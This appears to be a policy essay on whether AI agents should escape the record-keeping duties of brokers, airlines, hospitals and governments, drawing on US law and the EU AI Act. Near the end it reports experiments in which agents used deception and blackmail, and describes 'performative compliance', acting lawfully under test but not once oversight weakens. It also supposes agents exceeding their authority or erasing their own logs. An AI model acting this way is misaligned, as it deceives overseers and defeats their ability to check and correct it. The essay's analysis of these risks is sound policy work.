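# Should AI agents be exempt from the record-keeping rules that bind other powerful actors?

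## What a record-keeping duty is and why powerful actors are under one

A record-keeping duty is a legal obligation to create certain records, keep them for a set time, protect them from change and produce them to those entitled to see them. Banks, airlines, hospitals and governments have such duties so that other people can check what they did. AI agents now take actions with similarly serious consequences, and lawyers, regulators and developers disagree about how these duties should apply to them. Under parity, an agent's actions would carry the same duties as the same actions taken by an institution or its staff. An exemption would free agents from a duty that otherwise applies, either through an explicit provision or through a gap in the law.

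When a US lender refuses a consumer's loan application, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require the lender to give the applicant the specific reasons. For 25 months, the lender must also keep the application and the recorded information it used in the evaluation. Suppose software reads the application, fetches the applicant's documents, compares them with the lender's policy and issues the refusal without an officer looking at it. The applicant has lost the same loan, and the lender still owes the reasons. Must the software's own steps also be recorded, and who must keep that record?

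### Agents, logs and audit trails

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments, with limited human direction. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question and leaves the next step to the person who asked. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, which in the loan case is the lender. The company that builds or supplies an AI system is its provider, and the company that uses it is its deployer. The provider and deployer are often different companies, which affects custody, meaning who physically holds a record and can alter, delete or release it. If a lender rents its agent, the provider may hold much of the evidence of what the agent did.

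A log is an automatic, time-stamped record of events in a computer system. An audit trail is a set of records complete and secure enough for an outsider to reconstruct who did what, and under what authority. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe a system they deployed that had a log but no audit trail. It used agents to run identity checks on applicants for a consumer credit product. The system logged the agents' calls to other software, but an internal audit found that nobody could match the entries to customers' cases.

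Part of the trouble was that no single component made the decision. One agent retrieved documents, another drew conclusions from them, and a third combined the results into an outcome. To recover the reasons for an outcome, the team had to record the messages between agents as well as each model's output. Guda and colleagues report that none of the agent frameworks in that deployment supplied a usable record of each decision without extra engineering. They work for a consulting firm and describe one system, so their report is a practitioner's account rather than a survey of the market. It does show how a company can have plenty of logs and still be unable to answer a regulator's questions.

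Some logs also hold a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an action. The trace is separate from the action, so an agent can write that it will check a policy and then not check it.

### The five elements of the duty

Lawmakers who impose a record-keeping duty must decide what records an actor must create, how long it must keep them, how it must protect them, who may read them, and what happens if they are missing.

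US securities law has separate rules for making records and preserving them, both written by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Rule 17a-3 covers the records that brokers and dealers must make, and Rule 17a-4 covers how they must preserve them. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, reproduces the first rule in *SEA Rule 17a-3 and Related Interpretations* (2026). The duty to make records matters because a busy trader might otherwise never note when a customer's order arrived or who took it.

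Patrick Meson, a bank lawyer, observes in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Documentation Paradox* that people choose whether to make a record, while AI tools make records by default. Creating records may therefore take an agent little effort, so the argument is more about which records somebody has to keep. The defaults can still be wrong, as they were in the credit deployment.

Retention periods run from hours to the lifetime of a firm. The eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, the current text of Rule 17a-4, requires brokers to keep their main ledgers for six years and their order records and business communications for three, all easily accessible for the first two years. Brokers must keep charters and minute books for as long as the enterprise exists. The eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* requires airlines to keep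 flight data only until the aeroplane has operated for 25 hours, and does not require them to keep it beyond 60 days unless there has been an accident.

A retention period that is too short can defeat the purpose of the duty. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) describes a July 2017 incident in San Francisco in which an Air Canada jet lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, came down to 100 feet and flew over two waiting aircraft before it climbed away. Its voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and it had recorded over the crew's conversation by the time the airline's officials understood how serious the event was. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, listed 14 events with overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018, and at least 14 more after that.

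The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Congress have raised the minimum recording time to 25 hours for newly built aircraft, in stages starting with airliners manufactured after May 2025. The FAA estimates the extra cost at no more than about $5,200 per recorder.

Rule 17a-4 gives brokers two ways to protect their records. They can store them in a format that nobody can rewrite or erase, or they can use a system that keeps a complete time-stamped history of every change and deletion, including who made it where that applies, so that an examiner can re-create the original. The second option is tamper-evident, meaning that an examiner can detect later changes, though the system does not necessarily prevent them. Either way, the broker must have a backup or some equivalent redundancy.

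Rules about who keeps a record are separate from rules about who can see it. Brokers hold their own records but must hand them over immediately when the SEC, a self-regulatory body or a state securities regulator with jurisdiction asks for them. Aviation rules limit how records are used as well as who can see them. Under the general operating rule in the eCFR, the FAA does not use cockpit voice recordings to fine a pilot or to act against a pilot's licence. This rule binds only the FAA, which has no authority over what an airline does with the recording once investigators return the recorder.

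The consequences of a missing record vary most of all. A regulator may fine a firm for the gap even if nobody can show an underlying wrong. A court may punish a litigant for letting evidence disappear, as happened to Google over automatically deleted messages in its litigation with Epic Games. An airline may not operate an aeroplane without an approved recorder. Companies also lose defences they would otherwise have, a consequence central to the argument of the CLS Blue Sky Blog article. Directors accused of failing to oversee a business defend themselves with minutes and reports, and without minutes they have little evidence to offer.

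### What keeping a record does not include

Discussions of AI often confuse record-keeping with explaining a decision, publishing it or submitting to an audit. The law treats all four as separate duties, and an actor can owe one without the others.

A duty to keep records is separate from any duty to explain decisions, disclose the records or review them. A flight recorder stores the position of the rudder pedals but not why the pilot pressed them. A lender's refusal letter gives reasons but reveals almost none of the file. US presidents must preserve papers that the public may not see for years. The EU AI Act requires that systems it classes as high-risk be technically able to log events, but that does not mean anyone reads the logs.

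A proposal that AI agents must "keep logs" leaves open whether anyone will review them. In 2017 Memorial Healthcare System, a Florida hospital group, paid the US health department $5.5 million to settle a case in which somebody had used a former employee's login to open patient files for about a year. The department faulted the group for not regularly reviewing its records of system activity.

### Four duties compared

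The table breaks four American record-keeping duties into their elements. The hospital duty comes from the rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The government column covers the Federal Records Act, which applies to agencies, and the Presidential Records Act.

| | Broker-dealers | Airliner flight recorders | Hospital access logs | Federal and presidential records |
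|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they must create | Ledgers, order records, copies of business communications | 88 flight measurements on aircraft built since August 2002, plus cockpit sound | A record of activity in systems holding electronic patient data | Adequate documentation of decisions, policies and other official activity |
| How long they keep it | 6 years for main ledgers, 3 for orders and communications | 25 operating hours for flight data; at least 60 days after a serious accident; 25 hours of sound on new aircraft, 2 on most older ones | No period stated for the logs; 6 years for documentation the rules require | Agencies: the period in a schedule the Archivist approves. Presidents: no disposal without the Archivist's written views |
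| How they protect it | Full history of changes, or storage nobody can erase | Recorder built to survive a crash; the oldest data gives way to new | General safeguards on access and integrity | Legal limits on disposal and removal |
| Who may read it | SEC, self-regulatory bodies, state regulators | Accident investigators and the airline | The health department; patients can get a list of some outside disclosures | The public on request; presidential papers from 5 years after the term, some only after 12 |
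| What follows if it is missing | Fines, with or without a customer's loss | The aircraft may not fly without a recorder | Settlements and civil penalties | Up to 3 years in prison for wilful destruction; weak remedies against a sitting president |
| Legal text | eCFR | eCFR and FAA | 45 CFR Part 164 | 44 U.S.C. chapters 21, 22, 29, 31 and 33; 18 U.S.C. 2071 |

The brokers' duty grew out of a scandal, though not all of these duties did. Congress gave the SEC power over brokers' books in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, after the crash of 1929 and Senate hearings into how Wall Street had treated its customers.

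The requirement for flight recorders arose because crashes left investigators with little evidence, and it took three attempts. The Civil Aeronautics Board, then the regulator of US airlines, repealed its first requirement during the Second World War for lack of materials. The Board revived it in *Flight Recorders for Scheduled Air Carrier Operations* (1947), stating that recorders would help to establish the facts of accidents. It withdrew that version too, and was trying again by the time of its *Flight Recorders* (1957).

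aiREFORM's *This Day in FAA History*, which copies the FAA's chronology, lists the five quantities the 1957 rule covered: time, air speed, altitude, vertical acceleration and heading. Smithsonian Magazine's *On This Day, The Black Box Proved Its Worth* recounts that two airliners collided over New York three years later, and that searchers recovered the recorder from the one that fell on Brooklyn. Voice recorders followed in 1966 and 1967, according to Dennis Grossi of the NTSB. Recorders must now also log whether the autopilot is engaged and in which mode. Regulators therefore already require a record of what an automatic system was doing, kept on the same device and for the same period as the record of the pilots' inputs.

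Congress created the hospital duty through HIPAA, which it passed in 1996 partly to move medical billing onto standard electronic forms. It added privacy and security requirements because electronic files are easy to copy and browse, not because of a disaster. Scandals came later, and in 2011 the University of California, Los Angeles, hospitals paid $865,500 to settle complaints that staff had looked into celebrity patients' files without a reason.

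Presidents' record-keeping duty came out of the Watergate scandal. A month after resigning in 1974, Richard Nixon signed an agreement with the government's property agency that would eventually have allowed the White House tapes to be destroyed. Congress took control of Nixon's materials that December, and in 1978 the Presidential Records Act made the official records of later presidents public property. The Federal Records Act of 1950 came from a more routine effort to manage the government's growing mass of paper.

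### What the duties are for

All these actors hold consequential power, the ability to change other people's rights, money, safety or opportunities without their consent to each act. A passenger agrees to the flight but not to each movement of the controls, and a customer who gives a broker discretion over an account learns of the trades afterwards. These people cannot protect themselves by watching, so the law requires records that someone can review later.

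An actor's size matters little to whether it must keep records. Rule 17a-4 applies to small brokerages as well as large banks, and the voice-recorder rules cover some private jets as well as airliners. Power also does not always come with a full record. Juries decide people's liberty and deliberate in secret, and officials have some protection for internal advice.

One purpose of the records is redress. A customer who disputes a trade needs the order record, and the Federal Records Act expressly aims to preserve the information needed to protect the rights of people directly affected by an agency's activities. A second purpose is deterrence, which works only if the people under the duty expect someone to read the records. A nurse who knows that the system logs every file opened has a reason not to open a neighbour's. A third purpose, and the main one in aviation, is learning from failure.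 Investigators try to find the cause of an accident so that future crews can avoid it.

Proof of authority gets less attention than other records, though it may matter most for agents. Brokers must keep every power of attorney and any other evidence that a customer gave someone discretion over an account. An examiner can then check whether the person who made a trade had the right to make it, apart from whether the trade was a good one. Similarly, a log showing that an agent sent a payment does not show whether its principal authorized the payment.

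These purposes can conflict. The brokers' duty depends on the threat of punishment, whereas the voice recorder works partly because that threat is absent, since pilots who fear for their licences may talk less. When the FAA proposed the longer recordings, 37 commenters raised privacy concerns, and several of them, including the Teamsters union, expected crews to speak less openly. The FAA went ahead because it judged that the value to investigators outweighed the concern, and it kept the bar on penalties. Anyone who proposes putting agents under "the same rules" as other powerful actors therefore has to choose which rules. A regime modelled on aviation would collect a great deal, discard most of it within days and keep it away from enforcement staff, while one modelled on brokerage would hold the records for years and fine firms for gaps.

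### How seriously one duty is enforced

The brokers' duty has produced the largest recent penalties. Rule 17a-4 requires firms to keep the communications they send and receive about their "business as such". According to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*, that phrase has been in the rule since 1961 and the SEC has never defined it. Bankers and brokers had been discussing business in text messages and on apps such as WhatsApp, and their firms did not save these messages, which regulators call off-channel.

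The SEC (2026) counts 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties for these failures since its 2022 fiscal year. Compliance Week puts the total at nearly $3.6 billion since December 2021, including penalties from the derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The firms admitted their failures and had to hire outside consultants to review their practices. Their offence was failing to keep the records, so the regulators did not have to prove that any of the messages concealed a fraud.

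In the same April 2026 statement, the SEC's present leadership described the cases as a misreading of securities law and a poor use of staff, and noted that they had identified no direct harm to investors. This criticism has some force against the size of the fines but less against the duty to keep records, because a firm that fails to keep its messages also removes the evidence anyone would need to establish harm.

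The SEC may soon loosen its record-keeping rules. Its regulatory agenda for spring 2026 lists changes to the rules for brokers and for investment advisers, and labels both changes "deregulatory", as Sidley reports. Corso (2026), in *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers*, reported on 30 November that the agency had told the White House it could soon propose an update to the advisers' rule to lessen "compliance burdens".

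## Whether an AI agent holds consequential power of its own

An AI agent can refuse a loan or delete a patient's file, but it has no money, licence or reputation to lose. Many lawyers therefore treat it as an instrument and hold that the power belongs to the person or company using it. If they are right, that person or company must already keep whatever records the law requires, and agents may need no record-keeping duties of their own.

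### Five cases

Many programs can change people's money or opportunities without their consent to each act, so a literal reading of "consequential power" covers a lot of software. The table rates five systems on the features that separate trivial cases from serious ones.

| | Severity | Reversibility | People affected | Discretion | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Usually slight | High: the message is in the junk folder | Every sender and recipient | Two outcomes | Instant |
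| Personal booking agent | Up to the user's spending limit | Often possible, for a fee | The user and a few sellers | Wide, within the request | Minutes |
| Agent that decides credit applications | A home, a car or a business | Partial, if someone reviews the file | Every applicant | None to wide, depending on the lender's policy | Seconds per file |
| Agent with administrator rights at a hospital | Possibly fatal | None, if the backups go too | All patients and staff | As wide as its permissions | Seconds |
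| A thousand agents acting together | Small singly, large jointly | Low once the effects spread | Possibly a whole market | Divided among them | Many acts at once |

Even a spam filter makes choices that nobody wrote down in advance. Herbosch (2025) explains in *Liability for AI Agents* that a developer supplies examples of wanted and unwanted mail, and the filter derives its own rules for sorting new messages. By hiding a job application, the filter can keep a stranger from being hired. That changes someone's opportunities, so without a threshold the definition would cover nearly every program in use. The threshold also cannot depend on the software alone, because the same filter would be more dangerous at an employer that had set it to delete messages outright.

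When an AI agent books a trip, who is affected by the power involved depends on whether the agent or the user holds it. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a user who asks for a two-week trip to Bora Bora and within an hour has it fully booked and paid for. If the agent holds the power, the people it affects include the user, who agreed to the task but not to each purchase. If the user holds the power, it affects almost nobody else, because the airlines and hotels are willing sellers.

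A loan applicant, by contrast, did not choose the lender's agent and cannot limit what it does. The agent's share of the decision depends on how much discretion it has. If the lender's policy sets a minimum income and the software compares two numbers, the lender made the decision when it wrote the policy. But if the agent must judge whether a freelancer's uneven earnings count as stable, it makes that decision itself, because nobody has made it in advance.

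The hospital agent's permissions matter more than its task. If the hospital gives it administrator rights so that it can install updates, it could also lock doctors out, delete records or erase the log of its own activity. The definition is based on ability, so this power counts even if the agent never uses it. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle, and so has some control over the risk, with a patient who has none because they do not know that a hospital is using AI on them.

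A threshold that applies to each agent separately would miss the last case. If a thousand shopping agents each bought a few packets of a scarce medicine, each purchase would be trivial, but a city's pharmacies could still run out. Where the agents share a principal or a set of instructions, it makes sense to add up their effects, which would require a common identifier in their records. This is harder when the agents serve a thousand separate customers, because no single customer caused the shortage and the provider may be the only party able to see the pattern. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, expects that courts may need new doctrines for when several copies of a model count as one actor.

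Whether power is consequential should depend most on how severe and reversible its harms are, since a person can usually put up with a small or temporary wrong without any record of it. The number of people affected multiplies the harm. Speed matters too, because when nobody can step in to stop an act in time, a later review is the only check left. Desai and Riedl note that because AI agents work so fast, they might err at a greater rate and do more damage than human agents.

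An agent's discretion affects what a record must contain more than whether the agent holds consequential power. A fixed rule can ruin someone, but an examiner can reproduce its result from the rule and the inputs. When an agent exercises judgement, the examiner also needs a record of what it did in that case.

### The tool objection

Critics of separate record-keeping duties for AI agents argue that an agent has no power of its own. It is software that a person or company chooses, sets up and can switch off, and it acts on that principal's behalf, so the power belongs to the principal. They add that the law already requires principals to keep records when they have enough power to warrant it. They conclude that those records should suffice, and that also recording the agent's behaviour would add cost without making anyone more accountable.

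Agency law supports this view. It governs relationships in which one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal) under the principal's control. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US common law, describes both parties as persons. Powell, in an article on legal personhood and AI, observes that the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrumentality of the person using it. A shopping agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense.

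Desai and Riedl accept that AI agents raise the classic worries of agency law, such as how to set an agent's authority and how to stop it going rogue, but they call these agents "fundamentally software" and look to engineering for much of the remedy. A program usually reaches another company's system through an application programming interface (API), which accepts only certain requests, so it cannot complete a purchase that the seller's interface does not offer. Desai and Riedl consider some of these controls arguably stronger than the discipline the law applies to people, who may stay within limits for fear of dismissal or a lawsuit. Herbosch reaches a similar conclusion about tort law, the law of civil wrongs, arguing that AI agents largely resemble traditional products and that courts can adapt existing rules to the unusually complex or opaque ones.

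Congress addressed this question for contracts in 2000, in the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, or E-SIGN. *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2023) of the U.S. Code, which contains the act, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that initiates an action or responds to a record without an individual's review at the time. This definition is broad enough to cover today's AI agents. Nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". A person therefore makes the contract through the agent, which is never a party to it.

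State law is similar. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, shopping agents can probably enter into binding transactions for their users under such rules. The law firm Baker McKenzie points to a California statute that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Regulators have also tended to hold firms responsible for what their agents do.

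### What the principal's records may leave out

All of this gives good grounds for holding the principal liable. It does not follow that the principal's records will show what happened.

The principal may not know what the agent did. The Massachusetts rule covers such cases, since it binds people to contracts that nobody on their side has read. A lender can question a loan officer who refused an application, and a court can call the officer as a witness. If an AI agent refused it, the lender has only what the system stored, and if that is just the application and the outcome, the lender cannot tell whether the agent misread a payslip.

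Several companies may also have contributed to one act. The preprint *AI Agents are not ready* compares the simple case in agency law, one principal and one agent, with the usual arrangement behind an AI agent, in which one company trains the model, another may host it, and a third may build the software that lets it use tools. A lender that keeps perfect files might still be unable to tell that its supplier had switched to a new version of the model. Several agents may share the work too, so Guda and colleagues had to record the messages between agents in their credit deployment. According to Baker McKenzie, federal cybersecurity agencies have warned that responsibility for agents' decisions is difficult to trace.

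The agent may also exceed its authority. Lawyers distinguish actual authority, which the principal has given, from apparent authority, which an outsider reasonably infers from the principal's words or conduct. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of a bar manager who tells a drinks supplier that she may sign contracts for the bar. Desai and Riedl describe a software agent that runs a firm's social media campaign well, then takes over its sales and mistakenly sells a product at half its value. A sales ledger doesn't show what permissions the firm gave the agent or how it presented the agent to customers, but both could affect whether the firm must honour that price.

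Even a principal's permission may not give an agent the authority to act. Baker McKenzie describes a case in which a large online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browsing agent that had entered customers' password-protected accounts. At an early stage of the case, the district court rejected the argument that an agent necessarily inherits its user's authorization to use a platform. The court's order to stop the agent is on hold pending an appeal. If the ruling survives, a record of authority will have to cover the platform's rules as well as the user's instructions.

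An agent can also behave worse than anyone told it to. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, suggest that an agent might use criminal means to carry out an innocent command, and that holding the principal fully responsible would then be unjust. In that case, an honest principal needs the record of the agent's steps as much as the victim does.

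Defenders of the tool view can reasonably answer that a principal who is liable whatever the agent did has a strong reason to keep the evidence it needs, so the law can let it decide what to keep. This argument works for the booking agent, where a receipt and a card statement settle most disputes, but it is weaker when the evidence would mainly help the other side. A lender that suspects its agent of misreading applications may prefer not to store the proof, and an applicant who cannot find out about the error will not sue.

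### What the tool view settles

A court can decide whom to hold responsible for an AI agent's actions by classifying the agent as a tool, but a legislature must still decide whether its operation needs a record. Autopilots and office calculators are both tools, yet an airliner's flight recorder must log the autopilot's use, while no rule requires accountants to log their calculator keystrokes. The requirements differ because an autopilot can do more damage and events would be harder to reconstruct without the record.

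E-SIGN also leaves this question open. When another law requires someone to keep a contract, an electronic copy is enough if it is accurate and stays accessible to those entitled to see it for as long as that law requires. The requirement doesn't cover information used only to send or receive the contract. A company can meet this standard by keeping the finished contract, without any record of how its agent arrived at the terms. But E-SIGN leaves legal obligations other than paper requirements intact, so it doesn't prevent a regulator from asking for a record of the agent's steps.

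Baker McKenzie notes that the wording of the act's attribution condition leaves courts to decide when an agent's action is attributable to a person. If a company denies authorizing a purchase, both the company and a seller who wants to enforce the sale will have to show what the company told the agent to do. The tool view therefore depends on at least some records of the agent, because without them nobody can be sure whose tool it was or what its owner had allowed.

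### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues go further in *Law-Following AI* and propose placing legal duties on the agents themselves. The law would treat an AI agent as a "legal actor", an entity that can act and owe duties even if it has no rights. Developers would have to design agents to refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings.

O'Keefe and colleagues observe that rights and duties do not always go together. Young children have rights but few duties, because they cannot yet reason about other people's rights and adjust their behaviour. They argue that an advanced AI agent can reason about the law and adjust its behaviour, so the law can coherently give it duties, whether or not it has interests worth protecting. They answer the objection that an agent is a tool by comparing it to a knife. We blame a stabbing on the person who used the knife, but if a knife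 could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about AI agents replacing employees. The agents they have in mind can do anything an expert can do at a computer. A human agent must refuse an unlawful instruction and remains personally liable for obeying one. That safeguard disappears if a company or government department gives the same job to software that owes no duties. They call an agent that breaks the law whenever this serves its principal an "AI henchman". They are most confident about government, where immunity rules make lawsuits a weak deterrent, and uncertain how much to require of private companies.

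A simpler alternative would be to call an agent's act unlawful whenever a human would break the law by doing the same thing. O'Keefe argues that this comparison will fail when agents do things no human can, such as copying themselves, dealing with hundreds of people at once or erasing their own memory. It also fits poorly with the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs. That rule applies only if the employee has committed a wrong, so an agent would need legal duties of its own before the rule could cover its acts.

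The proposal would increase the demand for records. Many offences depend on what someone knew or intended, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to judge this for an AI agent. A court might presume that the agent "knows" any information it received while running, or infer its intent from the principal's instructions. It could also use the agent's reasoning trace as evidence. Each of these methods requires someone to have kept the inputs, the instructions or the trace.

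O'Keefe and colleagues do not settle which laws an agent should follow, and they give criminal and constitutional law priority over more specialized rules. If record-keeping rules were included, a brokerage's agent would refuse to discuss an order on an app that the firm does not archive. The SEC's off-channel cases were about discussions on such apps.

The main objection, a recurring concern among the more than forty scholars at the 2025 workshop, is that duties on agents deflect attention from the people who build them. A developer might present a badly designed product as a disobedient actor. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that developers and principals would themselves have to ensure that their agents follow the law. That would keep people formally responsible, but compliance would then depend mostly on the duty on people.

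The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes in its guide *Agentic AI Part II* that AI agents cannot pay fines or damages or appear in court. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, draws on financial law for a partial solution to this enforcement problem. Spanish investment funds and British authorised unit trusts are not legal persons, but they hold assets separately from their managers' and can face claims or regulatory sanctions. An AI agent could have a similar fund, perhaps a reserved budget for computing time, from which a regulator could collect a fine, though someone would still have to put in the money and administer it.

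Other scholars at the workshop thought the proposal did not go far enough. They argued that a court might have to give an agent a lawyer and a right of appeal in order to judge fairly whether it had broken the law. O'Keefe and colleagues concede in the proceedings that some such rights will probably be necessary.

Hernandez Delgado considers the legal structure workable but doubts the engineering. The paper cites experiments by the AI developer Anthropic in which agents used deception and blackmail, often despite explicit prohibitions. It warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent may appear law-abiding in tests but act differently once oversight weakens. The suggested remedies include monitoring agents after release, which again requires records of what they do.

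The deflection objection is particularly strong for record-keeping. An agent can write an entry and not delete it, but it cannot ensure that a server still holds the entry six years later, when the company may have replaced the agent twice. It also cannot produce files that somebody else controls. A duty on the agent could help create records, but people would have to keep them, protect them and hand them over.

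### Duties on an agent and duties about it

A record-keeping duty can fall on an AI agent, which makes the software itself answerable for the record, or on the person or company that provides, deploys or uses it. A duty about an agent requires a record of the agent's conduct but leaves open who must keep it. For example, the duty to record autopilot data in a flight recorder is a duty on the airline about a machine.

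In the credit example, a duty to keep records about the agent would add items to the lender's file, such as the documents the agent opened, the messages it exchanged with other agents and the permissions it had. The lender would still be responsible for keeping these records.

Some parties can carry such a duty more easily than others. O'Keefe and colleagues think advance requirements may suit developers better than ordinary users, because developers are fewer and can more easily absorb the cost. For records, it also matters who has the relevant information. The provider knows which version of the model was running and decides what the system can log, while the deployer knows what task it set and what access it gave. A traveller who books a trip through an AI agent may have only the receipts.

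A legislature that refuses to place legal duties on AI agents can therefore still require records of what they do. For example, it could require a hospital to keep a record of every command its agent ran, even if it decided that software can never owe a legal duty.

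## Where present law exempts AI agents and where it does not

A company that keeps no record of what its AI agent did may not be breaking any law. Some laws contain an explicit exemption, as the EU AI Act does for systems with exclusively military uses. Others leave a gap because their record-keeping duties are worded for other activities, and nobody decided whether agents should be covered. In other cases, legislators have enacted a duty but postponed it, so companies know what they will have to do and from what date.

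These situations call for different responses. Someone who objects to a written exemption has to answer the reasons for it, but a gap in the law may have no reasons behind it. A postponed duty will take effect automatically unless legislators delay it again.

The table shows whether the EU AI Act's logging duties, which cover only systems the Act classifies as high-risk, applied to each of seven agents in December 2026.

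| Agent | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores consumers' credit applications | Postponed to 2 December 2027 | The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use |
| Screens job applicants | Postponed to 2 December 2027 | The Act lists recruitment too |
| Controls a safety function in a medical device | Postponed to 2 August 2028 | It is part of a regulated product |
| Has administrator rights at a hospital | Probably a gap | Maintaining computers is not a listed use |
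| Books a user's holiday | A gap for the provider, a written exemption for the user | Shopping is not a listed use, and the user acts privately |
| Is under test in a developer's laboratory | Written exemption, disputed if the agent gets out | The Act excludes testing before release |
| Works only for an army | Written exemption | The Act excludes exclusively military use |

### The EU's logging duties

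The Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include agents. It covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as decisions. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two groups of high-risk systems. Annex I covers AI used as a safety component in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including credit scoring, employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

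artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces the main logging provision, which concerns a system's design. A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after release, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

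Article 12 specifies the contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. That log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. The provider of a credit agent must decide for itself which events are "relevant". The documents the agent opened, its permissions and its messages to other agents could all qualify, but the article mentions none of them, nor does it require tamper-evident storage.

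This vagueness partly reflects the purpose of the logs. According to recital 71 in the Act's explanatory preamble, records should help authorities check whether a system complies with the Act and help with monitoring after release. The Act treats AI largely as a product whose safety someone must check. A refused loan applicant, by contrast, needs to find out what happened in one case.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to do the same (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Both duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control".

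If a lender rents an agent that runs on the provider's servers, the provider probably holds the logs and must keep them. The lender may have nothing to keep, and Article 26(6) does not require it to obtain copies. If a third company hosts the agent, the lender and the provider could each argue that the logs are outside their control. The companies can agree by contract on who holds the logs, but the loan applicant is not a party to that contract.

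Six months is also short for a credit dispute, when US lenders must keep records for 25 months. A European applicant who complained after a year could find that the lender had lawfully deleted the agent's logs. The Act avoids this problem for banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance. They must keep the logs as part of their existing documentation under financial services law, so the agent's records are treated almost the same as the institution's other records.

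Deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist in decisions about people must also tell those people about the use of such a system. The notice alerts applicants that logs may exist but does not give them access to the logs.

### Powerful agents outside the high-risk list

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider intends, and much less on what it can do. The hospital agent with administrator rights falls outside Annex III because its intended purpose is to install updates, and the annex does not list computer maintenance.

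Annex I probably does not cover the hospital agent either, since the agent is not a component of a medical device or another regulated product. A July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also clarified that a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Functions that only assist users, automate work or improve efficiency do not count.

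The same gap exists for shopping agents, whether they act alone or in thousands. It is easy to defend for a single shopping agent but harder for the hospital agent. Legislators tried to limit the burden by regulating only sensitive uses. This works well for software with one job but less well for an agent whose permissions extend far beyond its task.

The amendment mentions "Agentic AI" in an annex of codes, under "other emerging AI technologies". Organisations that want authority to assess high-risk systems use these codes to state which technologies they can assess. The code that covers agents neither creates nor removes a record-keeping duty.

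### The postponement

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The delay covers Articles 12, 19 and 26, so in December 2026 no company has to keep an agent's logs under them.

The legislators said compliance had become more burdensome than expected because technical standards were late, as were the national bodies that would supervise and assess systems. The delay in standards matters particularly for logs, because a standard could specify which events to record, which Article 12 leaves open.

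European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. A separate international project, ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging in AI systems. Following the international standard would not give companies a legal presumption that they comply with the EU AI Act, because only a European standard that the Commission has formally cited does that.

For some agents, the postponement may become a lasting exemption. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system on the market or in service before the new start date only if its design changes significantly after that date. A private lender could introduce a credit agent in November 2027 and run it for years without having to keep logs under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

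Agents may fall outside this provision more easily than other software, because their developers update them so often. A provider that replaces the underlying model or gives the agent new tools may have made a significant change. But the rule also gives the owner of an old system with poor logs a reason not to change it.

The amendment creates two other exceptions to Article 12. One lets the Commission limit the logging duties for some regulated products, but only where other EU product law gives equal or better protection (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Supporters of parity could accept an exemption on those terms, since it removes a duplicate duty and leaves the protection in place.

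The amendment removes machinery from the products to which Article 12 applies directly and instructs the Commission to add corresponding requirements to machinery law by August 2028. These must reflect the Act's design requirements and the provider's duty to keep logs. The instruction does not mention the deployer's duty under Article 26 to keep the logs it holds, so a factory that uses an AI-controlled robot may have no equivalent duty.

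### What Article 2 leaves out

Article 2 contains the Act's written exemptions. The military exemption covers systems developed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including by private contractors. An agent used only to plan an army's supply routes is outside the Act. If the defence ministry also used it to screen applicants for civilian jobs, the exemption would not cover that use.

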